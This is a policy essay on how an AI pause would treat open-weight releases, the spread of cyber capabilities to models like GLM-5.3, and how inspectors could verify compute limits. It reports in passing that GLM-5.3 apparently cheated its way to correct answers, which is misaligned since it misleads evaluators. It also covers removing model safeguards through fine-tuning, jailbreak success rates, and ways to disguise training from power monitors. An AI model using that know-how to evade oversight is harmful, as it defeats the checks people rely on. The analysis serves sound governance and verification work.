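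A temporary freeze is easier to defend for models stronger than anything public. Governments could impose one in days, whereas agreeing on tests and pass marks would take months. Open models could also gain dangerous capabilities soon. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. If open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, one would match Mythos on those tasks between August and November. Once the tests exist, a freeze on all releases would be justified only if there were reason to distrust the tests.

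### Safeguards that survive modification

A developer would have a better case for publishing a strong model if its safeguards stayed in place after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) surveys the research on this and lists sixteen unsolved problems. The filters that developers of closed models rely on are separate programs, so anyone running an open model can switch them off. Refusals trained into the weights last a little longer, but people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove them.

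Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Researchers can therefore aim only to make the safeguards harder to remove. That could still be worthwhile, since a safeguard that takes a specialist team and a large dataset to defeat would stop many people, though not a government.

The most promising results come from removing dangerous material from the training data before pretraining. A model can't reveal what it never learned, so users would have to teach it the missing knowledge themselves. In several studies, filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. One method added less than 1% to the training compute, although it removed many harmless documents.

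Filtering training data doesn't always work, and one study found it ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Its effects seem to last best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering, and less well when they remove narrow topics or tendencies such as toxicity. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Researchers don't know whether larger models need stricter filtering, or whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text.

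Other methods act on a model that has already learned the material. Developers can try to erase particular knowledge (unlearning) or train the model to resist later changes. Özcan and colleagues describe both methods as early-stage, and also mention research on encrypting the weights so that only someone with a key can modify them. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it.

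Under a pause, developers can still filter dangerous material out of the training data for small, lawful models, but these models need filtering least. To do the same for a strong model that is already finished, they would have to repeat the pretraining, which the pause would forbid. Finished but unpublished models are therefore the least likely to get durable safeguards. A pause could allow a supervised retraining run for this purpose, but that would produce another frontier model.

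A flawed release is harder to reverse when the model's weights are open. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its larger gpt-oss model, which people download more than three million times a month.

### Four possible rules

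The choice of rule matters as much as the decision to have one. None of the designs below would apply to models that are already public.

| Rule | What developers could publish | Who could use stronger models' weights | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete freeze | Nothing new | The developer only | A clear definition of release |
| Ban above a tested capability level | Any model that tests below the level | The developer only | Tests that allow for later modification |
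| Fixed delay behind the frontier | Any model older than, say, twelve months | The developer, until the delay ends | A frontier that keeps moving |
| Controlled access | Nothing above a set level | Vetted researchers and institutions | Careful vetting and secure recipients |

**Limits based on testing.** Anthropic's position is closest to this design, although Dario Amodei rejects the word "ban". He published it on 26 July 2026, after critics accused the company of wanting to outlaw open models to protect its business, according to TNW's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). In Anthropic's statement, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt.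 He says testing would have to be global to work, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. If failure blocks publication, his proposal is a ban on open-weight releases above a capability level. If the developer only has to disclose the result, it could still publish a dangerous model. Disclosure might be enough for a closed model, which its owner can fix or withdraw, but it would come too late for open weights.

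US policy has moved away from testing open-weight models before release. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, recommended that the government define which models need testing before their weights become widely available. But The Straits Times reported in *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that the White House told leading companies on 4 August 2026 that its new voluntary testing programme would exempt open-weight models, including those of Chinese rivals. Tech Policy Press objected that Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 does not justify testing it less rigorously than the previous, closed version.

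A fixed delay between a model's closed release and the release of its weights lets developers watch how people use and misuse the closed version, and gives defenders time to repair the weaknesses the model can find. This helps most with software, where a patch may take days or weeks. It helps much less with biology, where Amodei worries that a capable model could let attackers weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case.

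A delay also works poorly during a pause. If developers may publish any model after twelve months and nobody trains a new one, they could lawfully publish every frontier model by the end of the pause's first year. Governments could instead require open models to stay a set distance behind the frontier in capability, but while the frontier stands still, this would amount to a fixed capability limit checked by testing.

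By contrast, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes a schedule to increase releases of American open models, because developers who need an open model increasingly start with China's Qwen or DeepSeek. AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the plan, any company that claimed this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, and each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish and no threat to companies' intellectual property.

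During a pause, the evaluation could serve as a tested limit. The schedule would be harder to keep, since companies would have no newer models to replace the ones they gave away. Evaluators would also face pressure to pass a model whenever a release was due.

**Controlled access.** Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish most models as they do now. If a model tests above a safety threshold and has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download its weights through a verified-access programme, as scientists already do with sensitive health data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a restricted environment that gives them no access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to open at all.

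Thinking Machines has proposed a similar progression in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. According to SmarterX, the proposal would widen access from a monitored API to a full release only as the evidence supports it. Each step before the last is at least partly reversible, so this approach addresses Barnett's concern better than a single yes-or-no decision. The verified download is its weak point, because once hundreds of universities hold copies, governments face the problem Barnett describes with limited sharing. The sandbox is therefore safer for the strongest models.

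For a pause meant to last years, allowing open release of models that test below a set limit, and sandboxed access to those above it, would preserve most of the value of open models with a modest loss of safety. This would require a short freeze on new releases at the start, while governments agreed on the tests.

### Speech and export law in the United States

An American release ban would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts haven't decided whether publishing weights counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s dispute over an encryption program, a district court treated software as speech. The appeals court then distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. That ruling isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

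Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that weights resemble object code, because nobody reads or discusses billions of parameters individually. They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and debate, but probably not the weights. Opponents could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts are inseparable. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to plan for strong protection anyway.

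On that assumption, a complete freeze is the riskiest of the four designs. Courts presume that an outright government ban on publication is unconstitutional, and the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to justify one on security grounds. The nearest precedent is from 1979, when a court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case because a newspaper had published similar information.

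A licensing system based on tests would stand a better chance in court. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. They point out that the Supreme Court has upheld limits on speech that might help terrorist groups without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They think a court would more readily accept this reasoning for biological weapons than for loss of control, which it might find too abstract.

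The government could also use export controls, but these have mostly not applied to open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security placed new controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Open weights were exempt because export regulations don't cover published software and technology. In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements applied, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous, and that governments should instead choose a mode of release to suit each model's risk.

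The department returned to AI models on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

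According to the legal site Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run without a US licence.

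## Effects on the spread of dangerous capabilities

According to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The effect of a pause on proliferation depends on the size of that gap and on who keeps training after the pause begins.

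### How far behind open models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026) in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gap at three months.

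The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released 4 months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost 7 months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

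AISI also warns that its figures cover only cyber skills and don't support conclusions about other capabilities. CAISI did find a difference for the same model, GLM-5.2, which was about level with a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks but closer to one from December 2025 overall.

Later estimates are similar. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index in October. In December, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited a lag of 4 to 6 months. He expects open models to match the cyber skills of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

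All these figures depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. GLM-5.3 beat the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it completed only three of thirteen multistage attacks set by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

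### A worked illustration

A lag in months doesn't measure the current gap in capability. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, had scored 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly eight points higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the same pattern on another index, where GLM-5.2 in June matched a closed model only 3.4 months older but trailed the best closed model by nine points.

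If the frontier rose by a steady 15 ECI points a year, a four-month lag would equal 5 points. Edwards and Emberson measured a larger average gap, 8 points, probably because closed models improve in jumps. The table below uses both figures and is only an illustration. It assumes that open and closed developers each gain 15 points a year without a pause, slightly faster than the frontier's progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was about 13 points a year. The capped speed of 5 points a year is a guess.

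Months to reach the frontier = 12 × gap / points gained per year

"Starting frontier" means the level of the best closed model on the day the pause begins. The last column starts from the 8-point gap.

| Scenario | Months until public models reach the starting frontier (5-point gap) | Same, with an 8-point gap | Rise in the public level after a year | Closed models' lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
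| No pause | 4 | 6 | 15 | 8 |
| Closed developers stop; open developers continue | 4 | 6 | 15 | None; open models lead by 7 |
| Closed developers stop; a training cap slows open developers to 5 points a year | 12 | 19 | 5 | 3 |
| All training and all releases stop | Not during the halt | Not during the halt | 0 | 8 |
| All releases stop; training continues | Not during the halt | Not during the halt | 0 | 23 |
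| Training and releases stop everywhere except in one country, which keeps publishing | 4 | 6 | 15 | None; open models lead by 7 |

A pause by closed developers alone would not make today's frontier capabilities public any sooner. Open developers would reach that level in four to six months anyway, though they might take longer if they depend on distillation, because they would have no newer models to distill from. The closed developers would, however, give up their lead.

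A training cap would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by about eight months to a year, and only a halt on open-weight releases would stop publicly available capabilities from advancing. The halt would work even if training continued, but closed developers would then have by far the largest lead, and the closed models a thief could steal would get stronger each year.

These results assume that everyone complies. If one country's developers keep training at full speed and publish their models, people everywhere can download them, and the release halt elsewhere achieves little. At present that country would most likely be China. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 is about 11 points ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on Epoch's index, so an American ban on releases would hardly change what the public can get. If the country kept training without publishing, it would gain an advantage over other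 states, but criminals elsewhere would have only the old models unless someone leaked or stole the new ones.

Two models with the same index score can also differ greatly in particular skills, such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). A developer can train a model to write exploits without raising its overall score much.

### The case of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best real test so far of how the scope of a pause would affect proliferation. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and attributed every gain to post-training on the older model's base. Axios says Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. A pause on pretraining alone that began in June would not have stopped any of this.

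The new open model, GLM-5.3, has capabilities that had been restricted in the spring. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. They found that GLM-5.3 has strong capabilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) reports that it built 50 exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The capability therefore became publicly available about five months after it first appeared, well within AISI's range.

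A cap on post-training might have prevented this, depending on how much compute Z.ai used. Limits on distillation are less certain to help. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which American officials accuse of relying on distillation, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when AISI and CAISI tested its ability to write exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible reason. If that's right, distilling a well-guarded model is a worse way to acquire this skill than training directly on cyber tasks. But Anthropic has accused Z.ai of distilling Claude too, so comparing the two models doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of distillation.

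A halt on releases would have kept GLM-5.3's weights private. Z.ai held them back for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. Fasano and colleagues still used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, and Irregular reported no refusals. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains when people distrust open models, but Irregular's results support the same conclusion, and CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

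### What no scope rule changes

People who have downloaded GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can keep using them under any of the proposed rules. They can also fine-tune the models to remove refusals, which takes far less compute than any plausible cap would allow. A pause that began in December 2026 would leave everyone with models that can already do serious harm, and no later agreement could recall them.

Attackers can also get more out of a model without changing it, by connecting it to better hacking tools, giving it more attempts, or having a skilled person direct it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. The public level should therefore continue to rise slowly even in the scenarios where the table shows no increase.

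Open models are cheap to run as well. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was considerably less capable, but an attacker can afford many failed attempts at that price. Better chips and software will lower running costs further during a pause.

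A halt on training and releases would slow one form of this progress, the improvement of small models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cites an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. That depends largely on developers training and publishing new small models.

Criminals can also run an open model on their own machines, where no provider can see what they ask. Saxe considers this the main danger in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, and expects small groups to manage teams of AI agents that break into networks and spread through them. On this view, the emergency began before GLM-5.3, and a pause on new models would come too late to prevent it.

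There is little evidence of actual harm so far. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, as observing that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its release. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran in private, and a month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have someone discover it. The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it didn't name the models involved.

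### Would a pause favour attackers?

One argument against a pause is that it would give attackers an advantage over defenders. Attackers would keep benefiting as capable models spread and became cheaper to run, while defenders would go without the stronger models they need to stay ahead.

The argument leaves out that attackers later get similar models. At the current lag, an advance that helps defenders in April is available to attackers by autumn. A new closed model therefore helps most if defenders can repair the weaknesses it exposes before a similar model becomes public. In the illustration, they have four to six months to do this without a pause, or if only closed developers stop. A training cap would give them 12 to 19 months, and a release halt would give them as long as the halt lasted.

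**Cyberattack.** Four to six months is enough time for some defenders. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that strong models finally give defenders the chance to win decisively, provided they give the work their full attention.

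A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and users remain exposed until they install the update. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it turned 8 of them into working exploits. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack six Firefox releases through flaws that Mozilla had fixed in its published code but not yet in the version people were running. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000. A pause can't remove this threat because GLM-5.3 is already public, but Mozilla and other developers can reduce it by shipping fixes sooner.

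Many organisations can't move that fast. The NCSC now advises them to patch within hours and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch. *A year to fix security*, a personal blog post by jyn, argues that AI can find and fix flaws in the time left, but that getting the fixes installed is the hard part. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, a critic of open release, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The hospital would benefit more from extra time than from a better model.

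Defenders would also have capable models to use during a pause. On 1 December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. A company could test its own network for about the same price, if OpenAI let it use the model that way. The models faced no human defenders, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, so the runs don't show that AI can break into any well-run network.

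How well the argument for attackers' advantage holds up depends on the scope of the pause:

- Under a pretraining-only pause that binds everyone, it's fairly weak. Closed developers could still improve their models for defenders through post-training, but open developers could do the same for everyone, as Z.ai did.
- If only closed developers stop training, it's right. Within months attackers could have models as good as the defenders' best, with no safeguards, and after that the open models would pull ahead.
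- Caps on post-training and distillation that bind everyone would slow attackers' gains while defenders kept the closed models they already have. The cost is that defenders get nothing better for the next round.
- With a release halt as well, the argument mostly fails. Attackers would keep learning to use old models, but defenders could do the same with stronger ones.

The last answer depends on defenders having access to closed models. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that smaller security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them. This is a good reason to pair a release halt with wide access to closed models for defenders, including hospitals.

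The extra months matter much less for biological weapons, because a new virus can't be patched like software. A vaccine has to be designed, trialled, manufactured and distributed, and Amodei estimated that a defence would take years even in the best case. A lead of four to six months would be nearly useless against a model that gave substantial help to someone making a pandemic virus. Even if a cap stretched the lead to 19 months, it would probably still be too short.

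It is uncertain how close open models are to giving that help. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models exceed its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%, and that they can increasingly support laboratory work in real time. Good answers don't show that a beginner could make a weapon, because laboratory work also takes practical skill and materials. The cyber lag doesn't resolve the uncertainty either, for the reason AISI gives.

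A pause could also slow work on biological defence, because stronger models might help defenders design vaccines or detect outbreaks sooner. Over a year or two the loss is probably small, since vaccines would still need trials and manufacturing, which take most of the time. It could be large if a pause lasted for decades, as some proposals envisage. But a single published model with dangerous biological knowledge could remain a threat until there are defences against every pathogen it covers.

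The case for a release halt is therefore much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Of the scopes in the illustration, only a release halt could keep the level of publicly available capability from rising for years. A limit based on tests for biological risk would have the same effect. A cap on training would be a poor substitute because it wouldn't cover models that have already been trained.

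### Time for defenders, or development out of sight

Project Glasswing was in effect a small trial of restricted release. Defenders had about five months with a model that attackers didn't have, and used the time to find thousands of flaws. Then another company published a similar model, which ended the head start. One company can delay the spread of its own model but can't control when the next developer catches up. A general halt would extend the head start by stopping that next release, and would help most where repairs are slow but possible, as in hospitals and public utilities.

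The opposing argument is that developers would continue in private, and outsiders would know less about their models. A company barred from publishing its weights could still train models, sell access to selected customers or supply its own government. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 using the weights that Z.ai had released, and AISI planned to test Kimi K3 once Moonshot published the weights. Under a halt, foreign evaluators would have to use a company's paid service, if it offered one, or ask for its cooperation.

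This objection is right about what outsiders would lose, but it doesn't show that a halt would fail to limit proliferation. A hidden model is usually easier to keep from criminals than a published one, because its owner can still block users. But hidden models make it harder for governments to judge how close a rival is to the frontier, because current estimates of the lag rely on models that anyone can test.

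The objection is strongest against a halt on releases alone, because training would continue at full speed with fewer people watching. A cap on training would leave developers with less to hide, and governments could also require them to give outside evaluators access to unpublished models. Without that access, governments could be deciding whether to lift the pause based on a lag that nobody could measure any longer.

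## Monitoring and enforcing a wider pause

Outside evaluators with access to unpublished models could measure what those models can do, but they couldn't tell whether anyone was breaking the rules on training, distillation or release, each of which leaves different evidence.

| Activity | What an inspector could observe | Who holds the evidence | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Large data centres, chip sales, power use, training code and data | Chip makers, data centre operators, developers | Runs on undeclared chips |
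| Large post-training runs | Much the same, if the run takes place in a monitored data centre | Data centre operators, developers | Runs on small clusters; earlier training of a downloaded model |
| Distillation | Suspicious accounts; records of training data | The teacher's provider, the student's developer | Distillation from downloaded weights; small collections of answers |
| Open-weight release | The published files, upload and download records | Hosting sites, developers | Private copies and private sharing |
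| Research | Publications, jobs, funding, answers in interviews | Researchers, employers, funders | Ideas that a small team keeps to itself |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six sources of assurance: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper limits its scope to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. That includes frontier pretraining and perhaps the largest reinforcement learning runs, but leaves out most fine-tuning and distillation. The s1 distillation experiment, for example, took 26 minutes on sixteen chips.

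Rules on training data are also hard to check in full. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify a rule that applied to 90% of a frontier model's data, but not necessarily one that applied to all of it. A limit of 100 million tokens of teacher output would equal about 0.002% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. Inspectors checking random samples would be unlikely to notice a violation that small, so they would have to rely on the developer's records and on what the teacher model's provider can see of its customers' accounts.

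### Finding the chips

The MIRI draft starts with chips because nobody can do a large training run without them. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Three linked eight-H100 servers in one building would count. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

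Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities. They would then update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep ownership of their chips and could use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find because of its size and electricity use, and one with 10,000 probably can be found too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The draft's limit is therefore well below the size that a foreign intelligence agency could reliably detect. For clusters of a few dozen or a few hundred chips, enforcement would depend on sales records, compulsory reporting and the technicians who install the equipment.

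New chips are easier to monitor than chips already sold because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. The draft would have inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility. For chips already sold, Barnett points out that smuggled ones may have no paper trail, that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and that some chips are in military data centres that no government wants a rival to enter.

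If a country suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval, up to twenty times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Blocking an inspection would look bad, and the other country could treat it as a sign of guilt but still not know what was at the site.

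### What sixteen chips can do

Nobody would monitor a cluster of sixteen or fewer H100s. By the draft's figures, sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed could perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. They would therefore reach the post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, at a cost of roughly $56,000.

A two-year run is impractical for most purposes because it ties up half a million dollars' worth of chips and gives the people involved two years to change their minds and report the run. A 73-day run is much more practical, so the post-training cap is harder to police than the pretraining ban, although the two limits look similar.

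The approval requirement is even weaker. Anyone with sixteen chips could pass 10²² FLOP in a little over a week, with no sensor or inspector there to detect it. The draft relies on owners to report themselves in that range.

Inspectors would also find it harder to recognise a forbidden post-training run afterwards than a forbidden pretraining run. Pretraining produces a new model whose origin they can question, whereas post-training produces one of many thousands of modified versions of a public model, and the weights contain no record of how much computing went into them.

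The problem is smaller than the 73 days suggest, for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. If it runs at 5–20% of top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI assumes, sixteen H100s would need between one and four years to reach the cap. Second, training every parameter of a model takes several times as much memory as running it. SLAI T-Rex used large clusters to train every parameter of DeepSeek-V4. The cap is therefore most vulnerable to supervised fine-tuning of medium-sized open models, which is also how many developers distil.

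Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might later have to lower the limit to eight chips. This would double the time to reach the cap, to about 146 days. Inspectors would then also have to find many small companies and university departments.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors at a declared facility know where the chips are but still have to find out what the chips are being used for. Most would be running existing models, but some could be used for a forbidden training run.

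The most detailed evidence would come from the chips, if they kept secure logs of their work. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in some of its own and AMD's security technologies. Flaws in a chip's design often can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

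Separate devices avoid that problem because inspectors can attach them to existing equipment. An operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors rerun random parts of that work on computers they trust to check whether the results match. Sensors then show whether the declared work accounts for all the power the chips used. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that operators could probably evade all the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

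Researchers have since tested some of the sensors. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Training, unlike inference, updates the model's weights, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the current. Their software told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen.

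The researchers also disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after training it on examples of the others. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. The fourth was a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model, and the software caught it 48–88% of the time. This weakness matters for a pause that covers post-training, because fine-tuning is a form of post-training. An extra rule raised detection to at least 98%, but the researchers designed that rule with this disguise in mind, so a new disguise might evade it more often. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

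The method also requires a probe on every chip, or at least on a random sample, and probably inspectors on site. A meter on the whole building would be far less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea in simulation. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at different times.

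Their detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to produce an equally good model.

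These results are encouraging for the pretraining ban, though nobody has yet repeated them with measurements from a real data centre. The detector also responds to any work with a similar rhythm, so inspectors would need a way to investigate alarms.

The two studies provide much less evidence about post-training. In the simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter could distinguish a data centre used mainly for training from one used mainly for inference, with four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background in both cases. The result shows that a meter can recognise a data centre devoted mainly to training, but not that it can detect a fine-tuning job alongside a busy chat service. Neither study treated reinforcement learning as a separate kind of work. Since most of its computing goes into generating text, it would probably look more like inference than ordinary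 training does.

Another approach is to record everything that enters and leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would store a digital fingerprint of this traffic. The operator could later show that its declared work matched the fingerprints, without handing over the data in advance. This could in principle expose a small job that a power meter would miss, but so far the device is only a schematic design.

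Governments could also limit a data centre's hardware instead of monitoring it more closely. Training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve existing models but not train large new ones. The MIRI draft allows this. If no method gave enough assurance, the draft would require the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stayed off. This is reliable, but nobody could use the chips.

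### Why thresholds wear out

Better training methods weaken a fixed threshold every year. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run at the draft's reporting level will match a present-day run at its main limit, a hundred times larger, after

years = ln(100) / ln(r)

The table uses 3 and 60, the two ends of the range Barnett cites, and an intermediate value of 10. The last two columns show how far governments would have to lower the main limit after two years to keep the strongest legal model no more capable than today's.

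| Yearly improvement | Years until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ | Main limit needed after two years | Time for sixteen H100s to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 10× | 2.0 | 10²² FLOP | 7 days |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 hours |

At the lowest rate, governments could probably manage for a few years by lowering the threshold and monitoring smaller clusters. At the highest rate, the chip rule would be nearly useless within two years, since inspectors can't watch every group of sixteen chips for five-hour runs.

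The rate of improvement during a pause would probably be lower than the historical rate, because researchers found many of these improvements by running experiments on large clusters, which a pause would take away or put under supervision. Nobody knows how much lower it would be. The draft provides for testing new models trained within the limits, so the technical body would at least know how fast lawful models were improving.

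**Distributed training** could also weaken the thresholds. Chips in a training run normally exchange results through very fast connections, which is why developers put them in one building. AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on methods that let distant sites train together while exchanging less data. If those methods work well enough, several small clusters could together carry out a run that none could finish alone in a reasonable time. The MIRI draft already counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, so the difficulty is finding them. Barnett suggests stricter memory limits, a smaller permitted cluster, checks by internet providers for suspicious traffic, or searches by intelligence agencies, though he concedes that a competent group might avoid the internet checks.

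### Restricting research

This erosion is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Barnett agrees that governments would probably need some restrictions like these to hold AI back for more than a few months.

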